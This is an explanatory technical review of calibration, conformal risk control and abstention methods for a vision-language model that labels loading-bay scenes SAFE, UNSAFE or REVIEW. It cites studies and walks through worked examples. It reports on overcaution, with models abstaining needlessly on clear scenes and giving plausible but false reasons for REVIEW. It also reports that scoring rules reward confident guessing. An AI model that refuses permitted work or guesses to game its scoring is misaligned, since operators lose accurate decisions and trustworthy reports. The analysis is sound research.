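Isotonic regression fits a step function to the model's scores, and a new answer gets the value of the step its score falls on. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of correction methods, calls it arguably the most widely adopted method that assumes no particular formula. Unlike temperature scaling, it can correct a model that is overconfident at one level and underconfident at another.

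But isotonic regression needs more data. The top step in the example has an accuracy of 100%, based on only two answers. In the loading bay, the lowest step for the chance of danger might contain 40 scenes, none of them dangerous. The corrected score would then be zero, although those scenes would be compatible with a true rate as high as 7%. The steps also create ties, so any threshold accepts or rejects all the cases on a step together. If an operator fits the method to the probability of UNSAFE, it can change labels, for example by lowering a score from 55% to 45%. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) describes a strict version, without flat steps, that preserves accuracy.

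With a few hundred labelled scenes, temperature or Platt scaling is probably the better choice.

### How many scenes it takes

Suppose the operator wants a risk of at most 5%, and the system accepts n scenes from the second half at the chosen threshold without an error. If the true risk were above 5%, each accepted scene would have less than a 95% chance of being right, so the chance of n right labels in a row would be less than 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. After 59 accepted scenes with no error, the operator can therefore be 95% sure that the risk is at most 5%, meaning that a system with a higher risk would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

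If the system makes k errors, the operator needs the smallest n for which a system with a 5% risk would make k errors or fewer at most 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenes from n. Statisticians call the resulting limit the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. One error raises the requirement to 93 scenes and two raise it to 124.

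The calculation assumes that the operator tested one threshold. Someone who tries ten and keeps whichever passes has ten chances of passing by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a lucky pass by the number of thresholds tried. With ten thresholds, each has to pass at 0.5%, and the number of error-free scenes required rises from 59 to 104. *Learn then Test* (2021) generalizes this idea by testing, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that the risk is too high. It keeps only the thresholds for which the data reject that hypothesis after a correction for the number tried.

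| Errors among accepted scenes | Risk at most 5% | Risk at most 5%, ten thresholds tried | Risk at most 2% | Risk at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 104 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 146 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 182 | 313 | 628 |

The count of 59 includes only accepted scenes, so a system with 60% coverage needs about 98 scenes in the second half to reach it. The operator also has to fix the number of scenes in advance, because adding scenes until the test passes is another way of trying repeatedly.

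It is better to plan for a test larger than the minimum. A system with a true risk of 1% has only a 55% chance of passing the smallest test, which requires labelling 59 scenes without an error, but an 87% chance of passing one that allows two errors in 124 scenes.

In the earlier calibration example, 60 of the 600 labels given at 0.95 were wrong, a measured risk of 10%. The same calculation supports only an upper limit of about 12%, so these results would not justify writing "at most 10%" into a site's safety case.

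### Prediction sets and conformal risk control

Conformal prediction reaches a guarantee by another route. Instead of one label, the system returns a set of labels, and the method controls how often the set leaves out the true one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe the common "split" version, which needs only a trained model and a calibration set. For a 5% limit in the loading bay, it works like this:

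1. For each of n calibration scenes, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A high value means the truth surprised the model.
2. Sort these values and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. With 99 scenes, that is the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new scene, keep every label whose own value is 0.70 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 30%.

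The empty bay, at 97% SAFE and 3% UNSAFE, gets the set {SAFE}, and the system acts on it. The orange cloth, at 55% SAFE and 45% UNSAFE, gets {SAFE, UNSAFE}. Since the two labels call for different actions, code turns that set into REVIEW.

If the new scene comes from the same source as the calibration scenes, its surprise value is equally likely to take any rank among theirs, so it exceeds the cut-off at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated.

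A set can also be empty. If the cut-off were 0.30, a label would need a probability of at least 70%, so a scene at 60% and 40% would get no label. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats a two-label set as a rejection for ambiguity and an empty set as a rejection for novelty. That reading doesn't suit the simple score used here, because with two labels, a cut-off below 0.5 never produces a two-label set, and the scenes nearest to fifty-fifty, which are the ambiguous ones, get empty sets. An operator using this score should send both empty and two-label sets to REVIEW.

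The 5% is also easy to misread. A set holding both labels always contains the true one, so it can never count as an error. Suppose 1,000 scenes produce 600 two-label sets, 400 single labels and no empty sets. If 5% of all the sets miss the truth, all 50 misses fall among the 400 single labels, and the system is wrong on 12.5% of the scenes it decides. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give the general formula:

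error rate among single labels = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets,

where ε is the error rate over all sets. They point out that several earlier papers used the wrong formula for this rate.

Conformal risk control extends the method from missed labels to other kinds of loss. The operator defines a loss for each scene, with a maximum of B, and a setting that makes the system more cautious. The method picks the least cautious setting for which

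(total loss on the n calibration scenes + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit. For the loading bay, the loss could be 1 if the system decides a scene and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration scenes and a 5% limit, the chosen threshold may leave at most 49 wrong labels. But this limits wrong labels as a share of all scenes, including those sent to REVIEW. At 50% coverage, 5% of all scenes can be 10% of the scenes that the system decides.

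The method can't use risk directly, because it requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Risk is a fraction, and raising the threshold changes both its numerator and denominator. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that risk falls when a wrong label is sent to review but rises when a right one is. A standard fix, which *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also describes, replaces each scene's loss with the highest loss it would reach at any more cautious setting. With this change, right labels no longer offset wrong ones in the risk calculation, so no threshold that accepts anything can pass.

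*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a bound that does apply to risk, but with some slack. The slack depends on K, the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one scene is removed from the data. If K averages 5, with 999 calibration scenes and a 5% limit, the guaranteed ceiling rises from 5% to about 6%. A score that ranks errors well keeps K small. For a single threshold, though, the Clopper–Pearson test is simpler and bounds the risk directly.

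Conformal risk control suits missed dangers better. The operator can calibrate on dangerous scenes alone and count a loss whenever the system labels one SAFE. Lowering the estimated chance of danger at which the system stops answering SAFE never increases that loss. To limit the share of dangers labelled SAFE to 2%, the operator needs at least 49 dangerous calibration scenes with none labelled SAFE, or 199 with at most three labelled SAFE. A site with few accidents may have to stage most of these scenes, and the guarantee then covers only dangers like the staged ones.

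A method can always meet its risk limit by abstaining, so a guarantee doesn't make a weak score useful. *IntroConformal* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 on photographs and met its risk limit with 25% abstention using a score from the model's own signals, while an earlier method that used CLIP as an outside checker abstained on 57%.

### What the guarantee covers

Conformal risk control bounds the average risk across new scenes and possible calibration sets, so some calibration sets will produce a threshold that is too lenient and others one that is too strict. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp tissue that a medical imaging model missed, and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the measured rate exceeded 10% on many splits. The Clopper–Pearson test gives a stronger guarantee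 to an operator who will calibrate only once, because at most 5% of calibration sets would produce a threshold whose true risk exceeds the limit.

Both guarantees apply to scenes like those in the calibration set, so they don't cover changes such as a new camera. Neither applies specifically to one particular scene or to ambiguous scenes as a group. Suppose the system decides 950 clear scenes and 50 ambiguous ones, and gets 10 of the clear scenes and 25 of the ambiguous ones wrong. Its risk is 3.5%, within a 5% limit, even though it is guessing on the ambiguous scenes. The operator therefore still has to measure review recall separately.

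The usual response is to calibrate each group separately. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) arrange groups in a tree, with all questions at the top and finer divisions below. Each group with at least 30 calibration examples can get its own threshold, set using the Clopper–Pearson bound and a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups. The system tries the threshold for the most specific group first, then falls back to those for broader groups.

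Salem and colleagues tested three small language models on 1,172 school science questions, half of them for calibration, with a 10% error limit. With a single threshold, Qwen3-4B answered 85% of the questions and got 7.0% of those wrong. With the tree, it answered 48% and got 1.8% wrong. The tree also reduced the share answered from 70% to 48% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 29% to 8% for Gemma-3-4B. It kept every group within the limit in all 500 trials for Qwen and Llama. However, the groups were easy, medium and hard questions, which the researchers sorted in the main experiment by the same score that the thresholds use. Groups such as day and night might behave differently.

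With the single threshold, Qwen's overall error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of the trials, although the procedure was meant to allow this in only 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. Another likely cause is that the procedure searched 100 candidate thresholds without correcting for the number tried, as a Bonferroni correction would.

Group-wise guarantees need far more labelled scenes. If the loading-bay operator wants a 5% limit to hold at once for SAFE and UNSAFE labels, by day and by night, each of the four groups needs 86 accepted scenes without an error. That makes 344 scenes instead of 59. The program also has to identify a scene's group before it decides. It can use the hour and the model's label, but it can't group scenes by ambiguity itself, because a program that could detect ambiguous scenes could send them to REVIEW without a threshold. A practical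 substitute is to group scenes by a visible feature that often goes with ambiguity, such as pallets blocking part of the view.

### Learning the thresholds

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*, use reinforcement learning to set the two conformal thresholds in their system, CAP. A score below the first threshold usually leads to a single answer, a score between the two leads to a set of answers, and a score above the second leads to an abstention. They train a small network to propose the error levels that determine the thresholds, rewarding it for accuracy, small answer sets and few abstentions.

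The tests compared CAP with two standard ways of building prediction sets, using ten multiple-choice datasets, five of them with images. The first method, LAC, uses the surprise value described above. The second, APS, adds up the probabilities of all the labels ranked at or above the true one, which tends to produce larger sets. The table shows averages over the five image datasets for LLaVA-v1.6-34B, the largest VLM in the main results.

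| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 86.6% | 0.80 | 0.03 | 1.9 |
| LAC | 84.1% | 0.74 | 0.12 | 1.4 |
| APS | 84.9% | 0.71 | 0.17 | 2.5 |

CAP looks better on everything except set size, but the comparison is weakened because its reward came from results on the test set. CAP could therefore adapt to the questions later used to measure it, while LAC and APS could not. Tayebati and colleagues also report that CAP meets a 90% "coverage" target, but they count both outputs that contain the true answer and abstentions that avoided a wrong guess, so a system can raise the figure by abstaining more. They acknowledge that a learned policy may overfit and distort the conformal guarantee. An operator who tried CAP would have to freeze its thresholds and confirm them on untouched scenes, as with any other threshold. The published figures don't show whether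 CAP would then beat a simple threshold.

### Looking again before abstaining

A strict error limit can leave a system deciding very few cases. Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) set the threshold of BLIP2, an older VLM, for a 10% error limit and found that it could answer fewer than 4% of the questions in A-OKVQA, a set that requires common sense about photographs. Their method, ReCoVERR, introduced in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, looks for more evidence in the image before abstaining.

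In an example from ReCoVERR, BLIP2 answers with low confidence that a floor has tiles of two colours. A language model then generates follow-up questions, including what colours the tiles are, which BLIP2 confidently answers with "red and white". ReCoVERR keeps a follow-up answer if the VLM's confidence in it is at least 1 minus the error limit and if it changes how likely the original answer is to be true. The system returns the original answer once the collected answers support it with a probability of at least 0.9. It abstains if ten rounds of ten questions don't produce enough support.

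On 1,075 A-OKVQA questions with a 20% error limit, ReCoVERR raised LLaVA-1.5's coverage from 59% to 73% and its risk from 16.5% to 19.5%. With a 10% limit, it raised coverage from 25% to 45% and risk from 8.2% to 11.3%. ReCoVERR exceeded the 10% limit in all five model settings, with risks from 10.9% to 14.3%, and exceeded the 20% limit in one.

Part of the extra coverage comes from accepting more risk. For one version of BLIP2, ReCoVERR answered 23.6% of the questions at 14.0% risk. An ordinary threshold set for the looser limit answered 21.9% at 11.9% risk, without follow-up questions. For LLaVA-1.5, ReCoVERR seems to have added more coverage than a lower threshold would have. ReCoVERR offers no statistical guarantee for either model, because its stopping rule depends on confidence scores that may be wrong.

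Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, add a guarantee. Their method, budgeted conformal evidence acquisition (BCEA), checks claims about an image, such as "there is a kite":

1. Calculate how much more probable the claim's words are when the model sees the image than when it sees a black rectangle. A claim that depends on the image should lose probability when the image disappears.
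2. If this score falls in a borderline band, crop the image in five overlapping ways, score the claim on each crop, and keep the highest score. A small kite may be easier to recognise in a crop.
3. Assert the claim if the final score reaches the threshold. Otherwise abstain.

The operator has to set the threshold using scores that already include the second look. Taking the highest of six scores can raise a claim's score but never lower it, whether the claim is true or false. If the operator keeps a threshold set on the original scores, more false claims pass. When Xu and colleagues kept the original threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in all 300 random splits.

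BCEA has two variants. The certified one fixes 17 candidate thresholds and seven borderline bands in advance, then applies the Clopper–Pearson bound with a Bonferroni correction for all 119 combinations. The practical one searches the calibration scores for the lowest threshold that passes, without correcting for the search, so it has no guarantee. The main test used LLaVA-1.5-7B and 3,000 claims about whether an object was present, one per photograph. Each split used half the claims for calibration. Xu and colleagues aimed for 90% confidence. The table gives the share of claims asserted and, in brackets, the share of splits in which the measured error rate exceeded the limit.

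| Method | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, no second look | 14% (0%) | 23% (0%) | 28% (0%) |
| Certified BCEA, second look at borderline claims | 6% (0%) | 32% (0%) | 42% (0%) |
| Practical BCEA, uncertified | 32% (21%) | 43% (11%) | 52% (16%) |
| Second look with the old threshold | 47% (100%) | 60% (100%) | 80% (100%) |

Looking again produced certified gains in coverage at error limits of 10% and 20%. At 5%, it reduced coverage because the method had to correct for 119 combinations instead of 17. With the same correction, coverage without a second look fell to 4%. The practical variant has much higher coverage, but its figures aren't directly comparable with the certified ones because it doesn't offer the same protection.

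The certified method also worked on claims that LLaVA wrote itself. Xu and colleagues took one object mention from each of 1,563 captions, and 20.6% of these mentions were false. With a 10% error limit, certified BCEA asserted 34% of the mentions, compared with 24% without a second look. With a 20% limit there was no gain, and with a 5% limit neither method could assert anything.

All these figures come from a small, old model. The method helps only where the image contains the evidence, and it gave no useful signal for counting, colour, relative size or whether one object was above another. For left and right, comparing the image with its mirror image, rather than cropping it, raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.77.

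A crop might show the loading-bay model a boot it had overlooked under the pallets, but it can't show what the pallets hide. Srinivasan and colleagues likewise leave ambiguous questions outside the scope of ReCoVERR. For the orange cloth, the operator could add a later frame or a second camera's view in the same way, by fixing in advance when the program fetches it and then setting the threshold on the final scores.

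## Training a model to use the REVIEW label

If the orange cloth scores as high as the empty bay, no threshold can separate them, and the operator needs a better signal or a different model. The operator can change the current model by training it to use the REVIEW label or to state its confidence more accurately, or by altering its internal activations while it runs.

### How ordinary scoring discourages REVIEW

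Suppose a right label earns 1 point, while a wrong label and REVIEW both earn 0. If the model's best label for the orange cloth has a 55% chance of being right, that label earns 0.55 points on average and REVIEW earns nothing. A guess with any chance of being right has a higher average score than REVIEW, and a guess with no chance has the same score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and developed it in a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Their proof assumes only that the list of possible answers is finite and includes a right one. At least one answer must then have some chance of being right, so it has a higher expected score than abstaining.

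In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. If guesses on ambiguous scenes sometimes earn a point and REVIEW never does, training makes REVIEW rarer. Developers also use test scores to choose between versions of a model. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular evaluations and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

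They also tested a simple way to reduce errors on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions without images. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether the two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer. Otherwise it abstained. The table shows the average score with no penalty for a wrong answer and with a 1-point penalty.

| Model | No penalty: one answer | No penalty: with check | Penalty of 1: one answer | Penalty of 1: with check |
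|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's score under ordinary scoring and raised it when errors carried a penalty. GPT-5's scores imply that the check cut its wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions but also cut its right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

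Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. When the prompt gave a rule equivalent to the 1-point penalty, GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But all four models adjusted far too little to the stated rule at penalties of 3 and 9, where they scored below zero without the check and would have done better by abstaining every time.

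### Paying for REVIEW

An operator who trains a model can change the reward. If a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong label earns 0 and REVIEW earns r, then a label with probability q of being right earns q points on average, so REVIEW is the better choice whenever q is below r. With r = 0.75, the model should decide only when its best label is more than 75% likely to be right. The penalty c in effective reliability gives the same rule if r = c/(1 + c).

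A single r can't represent both of the loading bay's thresholds, 0.98 for SAFE and 0.80 for UNSAFE. The operator could instead set the rewards to −50 for a missed danger, −5 for a false alarm and −1 for a review. But rewards this lopsided may teach the model to return REVIEW for everything before it learns to tell safe scenes from unsafe ones. It would then give no correct SAFE or UNSAFE answers for training to reinforce.

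*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested rewarding text-only models for answering "I don't know". Changing the reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. It therefore seems sensible to train with a moderate reward and use a threshold to enforce the strict limit.

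If the training set marks ambiguous scenes, the operator can also count REVIEW as the right answer on those scenes and as a wrong answer on clear ones. The proof about guessing doesn't apply to this reward, because it assumes that abstaining always earns zero. A fixed r encourages REVIEW wherever the model is likely to be wrong, including on clear scenes it can't interpret, such as the one with the loose steel hook. With the reward based on marked scenes, the model learns to use REVIEW only where the evidence is missing, so it should still guess when it is unsure about the hook.

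### A reward for honest confidence

Training can also target the confidence the model writes beside its label, with the Brier score as the penalty. If the label has a probability q of being right and the model states p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. For example, if the model's label for the orange cloth is 55% likely to be right, the expected penalty is 0.41 for a stated confidence of 95% and 0.25 for a stated confidence of 55%.

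The Brier penalty alone would be a bad reward, because a model could avoid it entirely by giving answers that are certainly wrong with a confidence of zero. RLCR, a method that Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced for text-only models in 2025, therefore adds a point for a right answer. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

q − q(1 − q) = q².

This rises with q, so the model scores highest when it chooses the answer most likely to be right and states the true probability that the answer is right.

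### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

A single confidence score doesn't show whether the model doubts what it saw or what it concluded. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains a VLM to describe the image, reason about it and answer, then rate its confidence in the description and in the reasoning separately, each from 0 to 10. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2ab/(a + b), which is weighted toward the lower score. If the model is 20% sure of what it saw and 90% sure of its reasoning, its overall confidence is 33%, whereas an ordinary average would give 55%.

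The answer key shows whether the answer is right, but nothing shows whether the description is. Xiao and colleagues replace the missing label with an estimate, which a program calculates in four steps:

1. Hide a random 80% of the image and measure how much the model's probabilities for the words of its description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image.
2. Measure the entropy of those probabilities with the full image. Low entropy means that the model strongly favoured particular words.
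3. Subtract the logarithm of the entropy from the logarithm of the change.
4. Compare the result with others in the same training batch and convert it to a number between 0 and 1.

The reward adds one point for a right answer and subtracts twice the Brier penalty on the overall confidence and 0.4 times the squared gap between the visual confidence and this estimate. When a reply scores below the average for its prompt, training penalises the least certain words of the description up to 10% more.

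With the Brier penalty doubled, a model facing a hard question with many possible answers could earn more by giving a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence than by making its best guess. If the model's best guess has probability q of being right and it reports q as its confidence, its expected reward, leaving the visual term aside, is 2q² − q, which is negative when q is between 0 and 0.5. Accuracy rose in the experiments, so this probably had little effect. It can't happen with two labels, because the more likely one always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

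The models trained on 12,000 visual reasoning problems. The table gives averages over 13 benchmarks, most of them about mathematics.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 52% | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| | RLCR | 70% | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| | VL-Calibration | 73% | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 61% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| | RLCR | 73% | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| | VL-Calibration | 76% | 0.76 | 0.07 |
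| InternVL3.5-4B | RLCR | 66% | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| | VL-Calibration | 69% | 0.70 | 0.10 |

RLCR accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained models. Asking for two confidence figures made little difference by itself. The smaller Qwen model's ECE went from 0.167 to 0.164, and its AUROC fell slightly. When training also used the estimate of visual certainty, AUROC rose to 0.75 and ECE fell to 0.12.

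The averages overstate the method's benefit for an operator with ordinary photographs. On A-OKVQA, which tests common sense about everyday scenes, the smaller model already had an ECE of 0.022 before any training. RLCR raised it to 0.112, and VL-Calibration brought it back down to 0.017. The useful gain was in AUROC, which rose from 0.58 to 0.70.

In a test more relevant to the REVIEW label, Xiao and colleagues removed the images from a set of mathematics problems and kept the text. The untrained model's average confidence fell only from 93% to 70%. The model trained with RLCR fell from 94% to 53%, and the one trained with VL-Calibration fell from 83% to 22%. However, a missing image is much easier to notice than a worker hidden behind pallets, and an average confidence of 22% is still too high for problems that nobody could solve without the images.

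The visual estimate could also miss doubt about whether anyone is wearing the orange cloth. An accurate description such as "a strip of orange cloth behind a stack of pallets" depends on the image and may use words to which the model gives high probability, so it would get a high visual score. The reasoning confidence has to reflect the doubt instead. The visual score is also relative, because it comes from comparing descriptions within a batch. The average is near 0.5 even if nearly all the descriptions are correct, so a visual confidence of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of such descriptions are right. Yang and colleagues' tests raise doubt about whether the trained model's overall confidence depends on what it wrote.

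VL-Calibration still gives an answer every time. To get a REVIEW label from it, the operator has to add a threshold.

### Rewarding the judgement that evidence is missing

HumblePRM trains the model to abstain. It is a process reward model, so it scores each step of a reply, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the end. Reddy and colleagues divide a reply into a description of the scene, a judgement about whether the description is enough to reach a conclusion, and a response.

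They trained HumblePRM on 3,000 replies with a right-or-wrong label for each step. Half were right throughout, a quarter had a false description and a quarter had a false judgement. In the loading bay, the three kinds might look like this:

| Description | Judgement | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Orange cloth behind pallets (right) | Can't tell whether anyone is wearing it (right) | REVIEW (right) |
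| An empty vest on a hook (wrong) | Nobody is in the way (right, given the description) | SAFE (wrong) |
| Orange cloth behind pallets (right) | Nobody is in the way (wrong) | SAFE (wrong) |

An outcome reward model trained on these replies sees the same label, "wrong", for both SAFE responses. HumblePRM also learns which step went wrong.

Half of the 3,000 replies concerned ambiguous images, which Reddy and colleagues produced with three image generators. The scenes included unmarked capsules that could be vitamins or illegal drugs, and an electronic timer that could be a hobby project or part of a bomb. Other researchers had created uncertainty by adding noise to clear images, but that can teach a model to associate low confidence with noise. For each image, a language model wrote a question that would be harmful to answer confidently and helpfully if the dangerous reading were true. The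 team deleted the word "safely" from these questions so that it couldn't serve as a cue.

In the main experiment, the team trained Qwen 3.5 2B, a small VLM. They first taught it the format using 1,000 of the labelled replies, then used reinforcement learning on 2,500 other image–question pairs, with HumblePRM scoring its replies. For comparison, they trained a second copy in the same way but scored its replies with an outcome reward model. This reward model was the same size as HumblePRM and was trained on the same 3,000 replies, but with only the label of each reply's last step.

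The abstention test used 931 image–question pairs that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had all classified as ambiguous. GPT-5.4 judged the replies under two rubrics. The first counts a reply as correct only if the model declines because the scene is ambiguous, so confident refusals and confident answers are both wrong. The second sorts replies into three categories: helping because the scene looks safe, abstaining because the evidence is ambiguous, and failing to answer for some other reason. The last column shows how often the models abstained on clear, safe images under the second rubric.

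| Model | Reward | Accuracy on clear images | Abstention on ambiguous images, first rubric | Second rubric | Needless abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | None | 47.4% | 48.7% | 21.8% | 0.26% |
| | Outcome | 54.7% | 48.3% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| | HumblePRM | 54.1% | 61.6% | 91.1% | 4.84% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | None | 60.1% | 59.0% | 12.1% | 0.17% |
| | Outcome | 62.6% | 55.4% | 28.5% | 1.25% |
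| | HumblePRM | 63.2% | 63.6% | 38.8% | 1.76% |

HumblePRM produced more abstention on ambiguous images than the outcome reward did in both models and under both rubrics, but the size of the effect is much less certain. For Qwen, abstention rose by 13 points over the untrained model under the first rubric and by 69 points under the second.

Under the second rubric, the published rates for helping and abstaining add up to 100%, so they apparently exclude replies in the third category. This could explain why the trained Qwen's rate is higher under that rubric, since confident refusals count as failures under the first rubric but are excluded from the second. It can't explain why the untrained Qwen's rate falls from 48.7% to 21.8%, because excluding other replies can only raise the share that abstained for ambiguity. GPT-5.4 must have judged many of the same replies differently under the two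 rubrics. The first rubric has no category for a muddled or unexplained refusal, so GPT-5.4 may have counted many of these as abstentions for ambiguity.

The rubrics also give different results for the outcome reward. Under the first, the reward did not improve Qwen's abstention, which fits Reddy and colleagues' argument that rewarding the final response can't teach a model to recognise missing evidence. Under the second, it accounted for 51 of the 69 points, but with more than twice as many needless abstentions as HumblePRM. The safer conclusion is that scoring each step makes abstention more selective. Someone training a loading-bay model can avoid this problem by requiring one of three labels and counting the REVIEWs.

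Needless abstentions would make up most of the supervisor's workload, even though their rate looks small. Suppose 2% of scenes are ambiguous and the second rubric's rates hold for all clear scenes. The untrained Qwen would send 0.7% of scenes to REVIEW, the version trained with HumblePRM 6.6%, and the one trained on outcomes 12.9%. With HumblePRM, only about 28% of the scenes sent to REVIEW would be ambiguous.

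Even the ranking is provisional, for several reasons. Reddy and colleagues report only one training run per method, so they can't show how much the results vary between runs. GPT-5.4 both helped choose the test images and judged the replies, and no person checked its judgements or the ambiguity labels. Some of the test images are also very unlike the orange cloth. One example pairs a request for investment advice with a picture of cardboard boxes in a warehouse. Reddy and colleagues also don't report the model's score after it had learned the format but before reinforcement learning, so part of the gain over the untrained model may come from that first stage.

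Gemma 4 E4B, a larger model, improved less. Its rise from 59.0% to 63.6% is about as large as the margin of error for two samples of 931, without counting variation between training runs. Under the second rubric, it still went ahead and helped on 61% of the ambiguous images that the published rates cover.

### Steering internal features

An operator of an open model can push it towards abstaining without training it. This approach, called steering, changes the model's activations while it processes a prompt. Pramono and colleagues used steering on their physics videos, and Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues built a more selective version in *Dr. No* (2026).

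Dr. No relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of directions called features, only a few of which are active at once. The method has three steps:

1. Give the model 5,000 answerable questions about photographs and 20,000 unanswerable ones, all with "Unanswerable" among the options. The unanswerable questions come from swapping the photograph, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or removing the right option.
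2. Keep the questions that the model handled correctly. Find the three features whose activity rises most when it abstains and the three whose activity rises most when it answers.
3. While the model reads a new prompt, add the three abstaining directions to its activations at one layer and subtract the three answering ones. A gate makes the change weaker if the abstaining features are barely active.

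The main tests used LLaVA-1.6, an old VLM with 7 billion parameters. The table shows results on UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images. The harmonic mean is high only if both rates are high.

| Method | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Prompt to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 |
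| Best outside threshold | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3 |
| Fixed bonus for "Unanswerable" | 29.4% | 53.8% | 38.0 |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |

Dr. No raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 17 points, but it lowered accuracy on answerable ones by 6 points, a loss of about one in six correct answers. A strength setting controls this trade-off. When Hasanov and colleagues raised it from 1 to 7, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 38.1% to 54.4% and accuracy on answerable ones fell from 35.7% to 29.5%. Random features gave a harmonic mean of only 35.6, so the choice of features matters.

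Simpler methods came close. The fixed bonus adds 2 to the logit of "Unanswerable", so the model abstains whenever that option is at least 14% as probable as the top one. This is effectively a threshold on token probabilities and needs no autoencoder. The bonus of 2 was chosen from a sweep, while the bonus of 1 in the main comparison scored 36.3, so an operator might not have picked the better value in advance. Even so, a gain of 0.7 points over this rule is small.

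MM-UPD pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version, and a method gets credit for a pair only if it answers the first correctly and abstains on the second. How Dr. No compared with the best threshold depended on what made the question unanswerable. When the question didn't fit the image, Dr. No succeeded on 57.6% of pairs and the best threshold on 54.9%. When the right option was missing from the list, Dr. No succeeded on 30.2% and the best threshold on 41.3%. Averaged over all three kinds of pair, Dr. No scored 44.4% and the best threshold 48.1%, although adding a prompt to abstain raised Dr. No's score to 49.2%. Dr. No was run at a lower strength setting here and reduced accuracy on answerable questions by only about 1 point.

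None of the questions used to find the features involved something hidden behind an obstacle, so an operator who wants to steer a model's answer about the orange cloth should look for features using matched pairs from the loading bay. The method also learns only from cases where the model already abstains correctly, so it may have little to learn from if the model never returns REVIEW for hidden workers.

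### Choosing between training, steering and a threshold

| | Training | Steering | Outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can adjust it later | Someone with the model's weights, the training data and the hardware | Someone who runs an open model and has an autoencoder for it | Anyone who can edit the operator's code |
| What an adjustment takes | A new training run | A new strength setting and another run on the test scenes | A new number, which the operator can try on logged scores |
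| How over-abstention shows | REVIEW on clear scenes, often with a plausible reason | Fewer right labels on clear scenes | Lower coverage, with a score logged for each REVIEW |

The computing needed for training varies widely. Xiao and colleagues needed about 240 hours on an H200, a data-centre chip, to train their smallest Qwen model and 1,900 for one with 30 billion parameters. Steering with Dr. No added about 1% to the running time, and a threshold adds almost nothing.

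An operator may need to change how often the system answers REVIEW, for example when the site hires a second supervisor and can handle more reviews. With a threshold, the operator can use last month's scores to count how many more scenes a stricter setting would have sent to REVIEW. A model trained to use the label has the old balance between errors and reviews built into its weights. Training it on many different penalties, each stated in the prompt, might let the operator change that balance by editing the prompt, but Kalai and colleagues tested stated penalties only on models that were already trained.

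Over-abstention is hardest to notice after training, because a model that has learned to explain its REVIEW labels can write "it is unclear whether anyone is behind the pallets" about a bay where the pallets hide nothing, and a supervisor may accept the explanation. The outcome-trained Qwen would have seemed very successful if tested only on ambiguous images. Both the training set and the test set should therefore include clear scenes with pallets and vests.

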